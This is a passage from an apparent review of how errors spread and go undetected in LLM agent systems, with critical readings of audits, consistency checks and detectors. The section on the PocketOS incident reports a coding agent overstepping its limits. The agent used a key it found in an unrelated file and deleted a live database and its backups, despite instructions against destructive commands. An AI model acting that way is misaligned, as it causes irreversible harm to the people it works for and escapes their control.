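By this measure, independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret for independent agents, because they have the highest value for extra work due to coordination failures even though they exchange no messages and the study records no such failures for them.

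Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level factor had no detectable effect of its own on performance (*p* = 0.658) in a regression that included the other measures of coordination. The regression covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They conclude that efficiency and coordination overhead explain the differences between structures better than the spread of errors does.

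The independent teams also had no way to correct errors. Each agent worked alone, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The teams' poor results show the harm of combining unchecked answers, which is different from an error spreading from one agent to another.

The study provides better evidence that a coordinator catches some mistakes. Agents left out information established earlier in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. The coordinator's effect on the final result depended on the task. It raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents could investigate separate questions in parallel. It lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2% on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before.

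### Errors that outlive their task

A message usually affects only the task in progress, but memory can carry an error into tasks that begin after the original conversation has ended. When a new task resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, a tendency that Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. This is useful if the stored output is right, but if it is wrong, the agent can repeat the error and store the new output, leaving another faulty record for later tasks.

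The comparison with error-free records helps show whether an agent does worse because its records contain mistakes or because it retrieves accurate records that don't fit the new task. Correcting the records would solve only the first problem.

Whether faulty records multiply depends on how often the system uses them and saves the results. Suppose tasks retrieve a faulty record ten times before someone deletes it, the agent relies on it in five of those tasks, and in two of the five the agent stores a new faulty conclusion. Each faulty record then leads to two more, and the fifth generation has 32. If every two faulty records led to only one new one, the error would soon die out. The threshold is an average of one new faulty record per old one. The model of spread between agents has the same kind of threshold, but there errors spread through messages rather than storage.

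The new records need not contain the original falsehood. An agent might use the note that City B is better supplied to store the rule "give City A priority for new hospitals". Searching the memory for "240,000" would not find this rule, and deleting the note would not remove it, so a repair also has to fix whatever the system derived from the note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes faulty rules becoming part of new rules in this way. The error can spread further if the system's answer appears on a website and a later search retrieves it as a source.

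*MemDoctor* reports that distorted memory records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points and that 97% of the wrong answers cited those records. The rise in failures is better evidence of harm than the citations, because an agent can cite a record that did not change its answer.

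## Which failure patterns appear in complete systems?

In most experiments so far, researchers put an error into a system on purpose and followed it. Complete systems also make their own errors, which researchers have to find in long records of ordinary runs. The most detailed audit, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), examined six deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. It used a test set called DeepHalluBench. Five of the agents are commercial products (Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok), and the sixth is an open-source system from Salesforce.

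The researchers chose the 100 questions to provoke errors. They ran two other agents on about 320 questions from existing test sets and kept the 75 that led to the most hallucinations (statements or actions without a proper basis). They then wrote 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable one. The error rates on these questions therefore don't measure how often errors occur in everyday use.

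### How the audit classifies errors

The audit treats a run as repeated rounds of planning, searching and summarising. It breaks the plans into single actions, the summaries and the final report into single claims, and the user's question into single requirements. It then looks for four kinds of error:

- A grounding error is a claim that its sources do not support. The claim is fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattributed if the cited page does not support it but another retrieved page does.
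- A noise-induced error occurs when the agent retrieves useful evidence and neglects it in favour of less relevant material.
- An intent error is an action that departs from the user's request, or a requirement that no action addresses.
- A propagation error is an action that looks sensible but builds on an earlier hallucination.

The audit compares each claim in the final report with the pages cited for it, and each claim made during the research with everything the agent has retrieved. A small classifier settles the clear cases and a language model handles the rest. Claims made during the research also pass if they follow reasonably from earlier supported claims. The language model also checks whether each action departs from the request or rests on a hallucination, based on the question, the earlier actions and the most relevant supported claims.

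| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Requirements neglected | Actions built on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

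Grok's interface does not show its plans, so the audit could not assess its actions. For Grok, the paper cites the Grok 3 announcement. Newer models have long since replaced Grok 3, so these rates may not apply to current versions.

Two people checked twenty runs by hand, which averaged about 286 claims and 155 actions each. At a fabrication rate of 10%, a run of that size would contain almost 30 fabricated claims. They also used these runs to correct the automatic audit. After three rounds, about 4% of the units they reviewed still had minor discrepancies. This discrepancy rate is higher than any propagation rate in the table, so the ranking in the last column means little.

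### Is propagation rare or a main cause of failure?

Zhan and colleagues describe propagation as relatively rare in their results, but in their abstract they name it as one of the main reasons the agents fail. Both could be true, because the share of actions an error affects is a poor measure of its effect on the answer. If an agent takes 155 actions and only the last one, a calculation, uses a false population figure, the propagation rate is 0.6% and the answer is still wrong. An average of 1% could also come from one affected action in most runs, or from a few runs in which a false claim misdirected nearly every action.

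The measure also leaves out conclusions, because they are claims rather than actions. If an agent invents City B's population and then states that City B has more beds per person, the audit may count the conclusion as a second fabrication. Some of the propagated errors are therefore probably among the 10% to 15% of fabricated claims.

The audit does not count errors that begin in a source, because it studies the language model's mistakes and treats the search engine as an outside source. A run built on the old population figure of 240,000 could therefore receive perfect scores for both grounding and propagation.

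A later part of the paper examines where errors start. It links two false claims if the earlier one implies the later one, and links a false claim to any action that, according to the audit, was based on it. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough of their work for this analysis. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain fell in the first third of the run. For Salesforce, more than 40% of errors fell in the last third.

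The researchers interpret the early concentration as a cascade, but it could arise just because early errors have more later steps to affect. Suppose errors occur evenly throughout a run and each has the same small chance of spreading to any later step. An error at the start would then be twice as likely to start a chain as one at the midpoint, and 5/9 (56%) of all chains would begin in the first third. The measured share is hardly higher, which fits the view that early errors matter because many later steps depend on them, but not the stronger view that agents are especially vulnerable early on.

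The links are uncertain too. One false claim may imply another because the agent repeated it, or because both came from the same gap in its learned knowledge. The paper calls each link a "potential dependency", and the researchers did not test the links by removing an early claim and running the agent again.

The 50 questions with short answers provide more direct evidence about the effect of single errors. A language model read each failed run, with its errors marked, and picked the earliest error that made the wrong answer inevitable. For most systems, this was usually a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. A rate based on actions would understate the effect of such an error, though here too the evidence is a model's judgement and not a rerun with the error corrected.

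In some failed runs, the audit found no hallucination before the final answer. The commercial products then often made up an answer, while Salesforce's system tended to report that it had found nothing. These failures may have happened entirely in the last step, or they may have come from a false figure in a source, which the audit would not have flagged.

In the 25 unanswerable questions, the false premise came from the user. Gemini identified none of these questions as unanswerable, OpenAI identified 28% and Perplexity 32%. Qwen and Salesforce identified 72% and 80%, but neither answered any of the 25 answerable questions correctly. Their high scores therefore probably reflect a tendency to decline to answer more than an ability to detect false premises.

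### Which evidence the agents use

The audit also found that agents drew mostly on pages they had retrieved early. Later in the run, they neglected more of the useful evidence, even when the search results improved. An outdated page found early could therefore influence the answer more than a better one found later, although the audit did not test outdated pages.

Zhan and colleagues report that agents also prefer information that appears on many pages. They grouped similar passages and compared small and large groups among the most relevant quarter. The agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. However, a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, which favours large groups. If an agent ignores 83.6% of single passages at random, it will ignore both passages of a pair only 70% of the time (0.836²), so chance alone could produce a gap of this size.

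A better model may not remove these patterns. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system on 20 questions, the share of error propagation that occurred late in the run barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. This figure only measures when errors spread, so GPT-5 could still have made fewer of them.

### Errors that occur together

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that developed REPA, examined a wider range of mistakes in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. They separated failures in using tools, such as malformed calls and blocked pages, from failures in doing the task, and used GPT-5 to judge both.

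Tool failures were a poor guide to the result. MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, made one in 72% of its steps on the text questions of GAIA, a test set for general assistants, and still answered 63% correctly. On BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts, only 25% of its steps had such a failure, but its accuracy was 17%. (The paper's text names a third test set, XBench-DS, as the one with the highest concentration of tool failures, but its own counts put GAIA well ahead.)

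Task errors differed by model. GPT-5-mini often stopped searching too soon (in 75 of 100 runs on XBench-DS), while MiroThinker more often kept searching with poor queries. On all four test sets, the share of MiroThinker runs without a task error was within three percentage points of the model's accuracy. The paper treats this match as confirmation of its error categories, but a judge that looks for a mistake whenever the answer is wrong would produce the same match.

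Two research systems, each tested on 100 tasks, failed in different ways. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted away from the request in 51 reports and added unsupported content in 25. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and added unsupported content in 80. The systems used different models, so the comparison does not show whether the model or the design caused the difference. The 80% figure counts reports with at least one unsupported passage, not individual claims, so it does not contradict the much lower fabrication rates in DeepHalluBench.

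Yu and colleagues conclude that failures often stem from error propagation, but their counts only show which errors occur in the same run, not whether one depends on another. For example, some reports by Step Deep Research both overlooked a contradiction between sources and added unsupported content, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a cascade. Of its 100 reports, 23 had the first problem, 80 had the second and 18 had both, about as many as expected if the two were unrelated (0.23 × 0.80 × 100 = 18.4).

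Open Deep Research's errors tended to occur in the same reports. Ten reports overlooked a contradiction, 25 added unsupported content, and nine did both, whereas chance would predict two or three. One error may have led to the other, or some tasks may have been hard enough to cause both.

### Recurring patterns

The audits use different categories, but many of their cases, along with cases from earlier experiments, fit a few patterns. In each pattern, most of the system's work is sound.

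| Pattern | Where it starts | What looks right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated premise | The search returns an old, undated page | The agent copies the figure correctly and calculates correctly | City B no longer has 240,000 people |
| Wrong entity | A query or tool call names a different city | The tool works, and the figure is accurate for the city it received | The answer is about another city |
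| Unsupported summary | The model fills a gap while summarising | The sentence fits the retrieved pages, and later steps follow from it | No retrieved page supports it |
| Qualification dropped in a summary | The model shortens "240,000 in 1990" to "240,000" | The number matches the source | The source does not give it as the current population |
| Citation that does not support the claim | The model attaches a link while writing the report | The link works, the page is on the topic, and the claim may be true | The page does not contain the evidence |
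| Correct reading of the wrong document | The agent opens a draft budget instead of the adopted one | Every figure agrees with the cited document | The document does not answer the question |

Comparing an answer with the page it cites can reveal an unsupported summary, a lost qualification or a bad citation, because these are failures of faithfulness. An outdated premise or the wrong document is a different kind of failure, since the answer can match the page and still be wrong. The comparison may also reveal a wrong entity if the page names the city it describes.

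### Do these errors disturb the run?

If a false premise changed how a system worked, for instance by causing extra searches, an operator could watch for that change. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) tested this with 32 GAIA tasks that came with a file. They altered the text or table that the system had extracted from the file, then compared that run with one that used the original. Some alterations resemble the patterns above, such as deleting a qualifier like "excluding tax" or converting values to another unit without changing the label. Others added noise to a recording or blurred an image.

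To measure how far a run departed from the clean one, they reduced each event to its type, such as which agent acted or which tool it called. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and divided by the length of the longer one. If a run adds six events to the original three, the distance is 6/9, or 0.67. Two runs with the same sequence of event types have a distance of 0, even if the agents wrote different text.

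Over 614 pairs of runs with GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B, the results were:

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequence of steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Changed sequence of steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |

Answers changed more often when the sequence of agents and tools stayed the same (77% of cases) than when it changed (about 50%), so an unchanged sequence was not a sign of safety. In one task, a watermark on an image left the sequence unchanged, but the answer omitted some of the required fractions. In another, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine, but the answer stayed the same. A likely explanation is that the symbols caused a visible error, while the error caused by the watermark went unnoticed.

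Token use was no better as a warning that the answer had changed. Runs that followed the same steps but reached a different answer used a typical number of tokens, while runs that took a detour and reached the same answer used about 1.5 times as many.

Mazhar and colleagues count a run as recovered if its answer matches the clean run's, but the clean run's answer may itself have been wrong. The other comparisons suggest that clean runs were often wrong. Answers were incorrect in 76.2% of runs that cost less than 1.2 times as much as the clean run, and in 83.7% of those that cost more than twice as much. Some answers may also have changed by chance. Repeated clean runs on 20 of the tasks usually followed the same steps, but the paper does not report how often their answers differed.

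### Measuring harm beyond the starting point

A changed answer does not show how many parts of a system an error has affected. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in a simulated finance system with seven specialist agents running on GPT-4o-mini. They altered either what particular agents reported or information that several agents shared, then scored how much each agent's output differed from an unaltered run. Their measure, "harm amplification", is the total score for all agents divided by the total for the altered agents, so a value of 1 means that the other agents' outputs did not change.

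Without safeguards, the average ratio was 3.91 with one altered agent and 1.64 with corrupted shared information. Total deviation was higher with corrupted shared information (1.20, against 0.87 for a single altered agent), so the lower ratio does not mean that shared errors are less harmful. The ratio was lower because more agents counted as altered from the start.

The ratio can also improve without any reduction in the total. In a test where the financial analyst reported a false stock price, one safeguard cut the ratio from 3.4 to 1.5 only because the analyst's own deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.36. The total stayed at 0.55. The "harm" score counts any change in wording, which would also occur between two clean runs, so it does not measure financial damage. The alterations were deliberate attacks, and accidental errors may spread differently.

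### A false assumption that deleted a database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post that Financial Express quotes at length in *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

During a routine task, the agent found that its login credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. The agent assumed without checking that the deletion would affect only staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, but the volume held the live database.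 Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident register entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage.

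The credential mismatch was an obvious error, and the agent noticed it. While trying to fix it, the agent wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to staging. If that had been true, the same command would probably have deleted only some test data. But the deletion would still have been unjustified, because Crane had not asked for it and the agent's instructions warned against destructive commands.

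The evidence for the agent's assumption is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. Models can produce a plausible reason after the fact, as they did when they justified a broken calculator's results, so the explanation is weaker evidence than the sequence of actions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane put more blame on the missing confirmation, the location of the backups and the key's broad permissions. He had also assumed, without checking, that a key made for web domains could do nothing else.

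In a similar incident three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). This time, the backups restored only part of the data.

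## Can a check on each step, or on repeated answers, find a consistent error?

In the runs that Mazhar and colleagues compared, an unchanged sequence of steps did not indicate a correct answer, so a check has to examine the claims themselves. Developers mostly use three kinds of check that don't require knowing the right answer. One tests whether a step's output follows from its input, another whether the model gives the same answer when sampled again, and a third whether any claims contradict each other. The hospital answer passes all three, even though it uses an outdated population of 240,000 for City B.

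| Check | What it compares | Result for City B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output follow from the input? | 900 beds and 240,000 people with the ratio of 3.75 per 1,000 | The division is right |
| Does the answer repeat? | Ten new answers from the same retrieved pages | Probably all ten put City B ahead |
| Do the claims conflict? | Both bed counts, both populations and both ratios | All of them could be true together |

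The first two checks are local consistency checks, because they compare a step's output only with its input or with other outputs of the same model.

### Why the verdict cannot depend on the truth

A page that gives City B's population as 240,000 may be correct, or it may be out of date and the real population 360,000. The page, the question and the calculation are the same in both cases, so a check that receives only this text returns the same verdict. If the check involves chance, as a language model's answer usually does, it raises an alarm with the same probability in both cases. It can catch the false figure only as often as it would reject the same figure if it were true, and making the check stricter raises both rates.

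A check can get around this in two ways. The input may contain a clue, such as a list of City B's districts whose populations add up to 360,000, or the checker may use outside knowledge, such as a newer figure from its training or the result of a further query. Dip and colleagues' test of whether a database's counts add up is an example of the second, because it sends new queries. A language model always uses some learned knowledge when it checks, so the argument applies to it only where that knowledge doesn't help.

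A missing detail, like the date on the old page, is harder to use as a clue. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws in chains of reasoning. Over five calls, the models found every contradiction every time, but found only 42% of the omissions in any of the calls. With a generic prompt they found 31% of omissions, and with one that listed the possible kinds of error they found 79%. Both prompts led to false alarms on 20% of sound chains. Telling a model to look for missing dates might therefore help with the hospital page, although the test concerned gaps in reasoning rather than in sources.

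### What step checkers take for granted

This limit is explicit in some methods. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to train a checker that reads a problem and the reasoning so far, then accepts or rejects the latest step. The checker must judge whether that step is valid, assuming all earlier steps are correct. If an earlier step is faulty, either verdict is allowed. The checker can still find the first faulty step by working through the chain in order and stopping at the first rejection. In the hospital example, every step after retrieval is valid, so the checker would reach the end without stopping.

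You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, address a related problem: a checker that reads a whole chain may accept a step because it follows from an earlier mistake. In their example, a model wrongly arrives at 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 and then correctly derives *x* = 5. Their method, ARES, judges each step using only claims that it has already accepted. It works as follows:

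1. Include each starting claim with a probability set in advance.
2. Estimate the probability that the included claims imply the next step, and include that step with the same probability.
3. Continue to the end of the chain, repeat the whole process many times, and average the estimates for each step.

For the hospital question, the starting claims are the two bed counts and the two populations. If ARES always includes them, every later step follows and scores close to 1. If someone sets the reliability of City B's population at 50%, ARES leaves it out of about half the samples, and the ratio and the comparison score about 0.5. The lower score is a useful warning, but it comes from the 50% entered in advance and would be the same if the population were correct. The ARES paper (You et al.) states that the accuracy of the starting claims is "assumed to be validated by external mechanisms".

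ARES also comes with a statistical guarantee on the sampling error in its scores. With four steps to check, 254 samples are enough for all the estimated scores to be within 0.1 of their exact values with 95% probability. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the starting claims are true.

On long artificial chains, ARES reached an F1 score of 90.3%, which was 27.6 points higher than existing methods. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. On PRMBench, a benchmark for step checkers, ARES did no better than a model that judged the whole chain at once (0.640 against 0.643 with GPT-4o-mini).

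Another approach is to record which earlier steps each step depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid in itself but has an incorrect premise. The paper's program first checks each step against its own premises, then follows the recorded dependencies to find valid steps that depend on faulty ones. Checking each step against only its own premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points on mathematics problems. The program can identify the affected later steps only after a check has marked an earlier step as wrong, and no check does so in the hospital example.

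### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question again can reveal that it is guessing, because its answer will often change. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that this method misses. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at each point, and sampled 15 more answers at random. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it. A separate model judged two answers to have the same meaning if each implied the other.

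They then tested several ways of detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning. The method groups the answers by meaning and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten samples give City B's population as 240,000, the entropy is 0. If seven give 240,000 and three give 360,000, it is about 0.61, and the disagreement serves as a warning.

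The results use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of short factual questions.

| Method | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
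| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors largely because of how those errors are defined. An error on which 15 samples agree will almost always have an entropy near 0 when the detector draws ten more. Suppose 90% of right answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 10% vary. When the detector compares an error with a right answer, it then ties 90% of the time and ranks the right answer as more suspicious the other 10%, which gives an AUROC of 0.45. Several measured values are close to this.

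The other rows are more informative because those methods do not measure repetition, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Even the classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on answers labelled right or wrong was less accurate on these errors. Adding a classifier that used a second model's internal states raised its AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08. The gain was 0.05 to 0.10 when they trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

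The second model was larger than the first in all these tests. In a separate comparison on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best result with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came without using the smaller model's internal states. So at least part of the improvement probably comes from outside knowledge, which helps only if the second model doesn't make the same error.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. These models date from 2024 and answered from learned knowledge alone. A false figure copied from a retrieved page might repeat even more reliably, because it is in the context every time.

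Widely held misconceptions are another source of repeated errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Unlike Tan and colleagues' test, this one was not limited to repeated errors.

An error that builds on an earlier one may be harder to detect than the original. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a series with the false claims that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. These averages cover only false claims. If semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, it may lose less of its ability to detect errors than this drop suggests.

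### What screening leaves behind

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly. When sampled again, it repeats 810 of the correct answers and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. Keeping only the repeated answers lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.7% (40 of 850).

Now suppose a better model makes 50 fewer unstable errors but the same number of stable ones.

| | Original model | Better model |
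|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before screening | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Wrong answers after screening | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 40 of 895 (4.5%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 90 | 95 |

Screening the better model's answers hardly helps. It rejects 95 correct answers to remove ten wrong ones, and the error rate falls only from 5% to 4.5%.

Recent models show a similar pattern on financial questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional exams and financial tables. They changed each question in ten ways rather than just repeating it, for example by rewording it, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text.

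Of 23,170 results, 2,014 (8.7%) were wrong. Keeping only those with a consistency score of at least 0.8 left 20,792 results, of which 1,213 (5.8%) were wrong. The filter cut the error rate by about a third, but it rejected 1,577 correct results along with 801 wrong ones. In 77.7% of the remaining errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 60% of all errors passed the filter, but the filter kept 90% of all results. Inconsistent results were wrong 34% of the time, far more often than consistent ones, so checking consistency did help to identify errors. The results came from only about 800 questions, so one persistent misunderstanding could account for many of the errors.

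Screening by agreement can do even less on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, gpt-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, and still wrong 48% of the time among the 77% of results in which at least 80% of samples agreed. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same threshold lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%. The answers came from students' coursework, which didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding found similarly high agreement and 48% accuracy in a smaller test with a recorded version of gpt-4.1.

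Reasoning before answering can make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five of eight samples are wrong, four giving 12 and one giving 15, this probability is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Reasoning raised the probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems.

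It also reduced the number of errors. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. In a broader comparison of eight models on the mathematics problems, majority voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned, so the greater similarity of errors did not make voting less useful overall.

Many errors in strong models and compound systems still vary between attempts. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on a US law school admission exam, voting over five answers raised GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 practice questions from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this gain negligible, but voting corrected 18 of about 28 errors. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran a GPT-5.1 agent four times on each of 200 questions that required a scientific simulator. The agent was always wrong on 40 questions and sometimes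 wrong on 118. Even on those 40, its wrong answers may have differed between runs.

Comparing repeated answers is therefore worthwhile, especially where other checks are poor. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested warning signs that take little computation on an Apple model that runs on the user's device, and found that only comparing repeated answers reliably separated right from wrong on both factual and reasoning questions. But more samples won't reveal most of the errors that remain after this check.

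### Claims that agree in pairs but not together

A contradiction check compares different claims rather than repeated answers. *SymStep* (2026), a method for logic puzzles, tests each new deduction against those already accepted. In one example, a model works out that Adam is the engineer but lists his job as teacher in the final answer, a claim the check would block.

Comparing claims only two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a report on three cities contains these claims:

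- City A has more beds per person than City B.
- City B has more beds per person than City C.
- City C has more beds per person than City A.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of beds per 1,000 people, then (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*) is always 0, so the three brackets cannot all be positive, as the claims require. Checking every group of three claims would find this contradiction, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of claims. The research runs that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand averaged about 286 claims, which form 40,755 pairs and almost 3.9 million groups of three.

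*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) proposes a more systematic method based on sheaves. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that assigns data to the parts of a whole and specifies how those data must agree where the parts overlap. The paper compares the problem to the Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each corner looks like part of a real object but the whole object cannot exist.

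In the example of the three cities, the local data are the gaps between pairs of cities, and a global solution is a set of figures, one for each city, whose differences match all the gaps. If all three claimed gaps are 1, they add up to 3 around the loop instead of 0, so no solution exists. In sheaf theory, such a mismatch is called an obstruction. The consistency radius measures how far the local data are from fitting together. If the gaps were 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9, they would add up to 0.1, and changing each by about 0.03 would make them fit. A mismatch that small could come from rounding.

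The paper tests only the local part of this proposal. Huntsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, 100 times per pair. One set contained "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies". Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Both models sometimes gave lower ratings to the pair about flat planets and a flat earth because they detected that one claim had consequences for the other. The researchers outline how to combine such ratings across many documents but do not build a system to do it. Testing whether many logical claims can all be true also takes a great deal of computation in general.

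Even a perfect test of global consistency would not show that an answer is true. The claims in the hospital answer are consistent because they could all be true if City B had 240,000 people. Replacing that figure with 360,000 and recalculating gives another consistent set. The two sets can't both be true, and a consistency test can't determine which one is.

Adding a true claim can expose a consistent error. If the system also retrieves current populations of 200,000 and 160,000 for City B's two districts, their total of 360,000 contradicts the old page. The contradiction shows that at least one claim is wrong, but not which one. Deleting the district figures would restore consistency just as well as correcting the city's population.

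### A detector for cascading errors

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, proposes a detector called CHARM that follows a run from its first retrieval to its answer. He defines a cascading hallucination by four conditions:

1. One stage produces a factual error.
2. The next stage receives that error as valid context.
3. The next stage's output is coherent given this context, but factually false.
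4. The error stays the same size or grows.

The paper then presents a lemma that the output of each step in a cascade passes a standard check. In the proof, the output is coherent with its input by definition, so it scores high on a check of whether the input supports it. The lemma therefore mostly restates the third condition and doesn't show how many real errors meet it.

It also fails for the first error in some of Mishra's own cases. In an "inference cascade", the system retrieves correct evidence but draws a wrong conclusion from it. A step check could catch that conclusion because the evidence does not support it, and the paper lists a drop in this support as the main warning sign.

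CHARM combines three scores between 0 and 1. A fact verifier tests whether the evidence retrieved at the start supports each stage's output. A consistency tracker measures how far the meaning of the outputs drifts, and a confidence monitor looks for unexpected rises in the model's confidence. CHARM stops the run if

0.4 × fact score + 0.4 × drift score + 0.2 × confidence score ≥ 0.55

No component can stop a run on its own, since even the highest fact score adds only 0.4. But the paper reports that the fact verifier alone detected 61.2% of cascades in one dataset, so that test must have used a different rule.

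Mishra tested CHARM on 1,500 GPT-4o agent runs with deliberately introduced errors. CHARM detected 89.4% of the errors within one stage of their introduction and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. (The paper gives a total of 500 clean runs, but the sets it lists add up to 600.) When Mishra added misleading documents to one set of runs, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and the false-alarm rate rose to 7.8%.

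In the same tests, the model flagged 12.8% of the corrupted runs and 14.5% of the clean ones when asked to review its own final answer. One would expect this from a check with no useful information beyond the text it reviews. The comparison with CHARM is less clear, because the paper counts only detections made before the final output, and a review of the final answer comes too late to count.

Introduced errors also seem easier to find than natural ones. CHARM flagged all the introduced errors before the final stage, but only 38 of 50 runs that had failed naturally. In the other 12, the error arose in the final stage, where CHARM's comparisons between stages could not detect it.

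How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on how common cascades are. At the reported rates, if 100 of 1,000 runs contain a cascade, CHARM would raise about 89 correct alarms and 48 false ones. If only 20 contain one, it would raise about 18 correct alarms and 52 false ones, so roughly three in four would be false.

CHARM's biggest weakness for the hospital question is its reliance on the evidence retrieved first. Because the first document may be wrong, the fact verifier also compares each output with a summary of the top three search results. To imitate a bad retrieval, Mishra replaced only the top document with a false one, so the other results could still contradict it. In a real search, the three results may all repeat City B's old population. The ratio of 3.75 would then agree with both the first document and the summary, while a later step that used the correct figure of 360,000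 would disagree with them and raise the fact verifier's score.

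## Does agreement between models or sources show that a claim is true?

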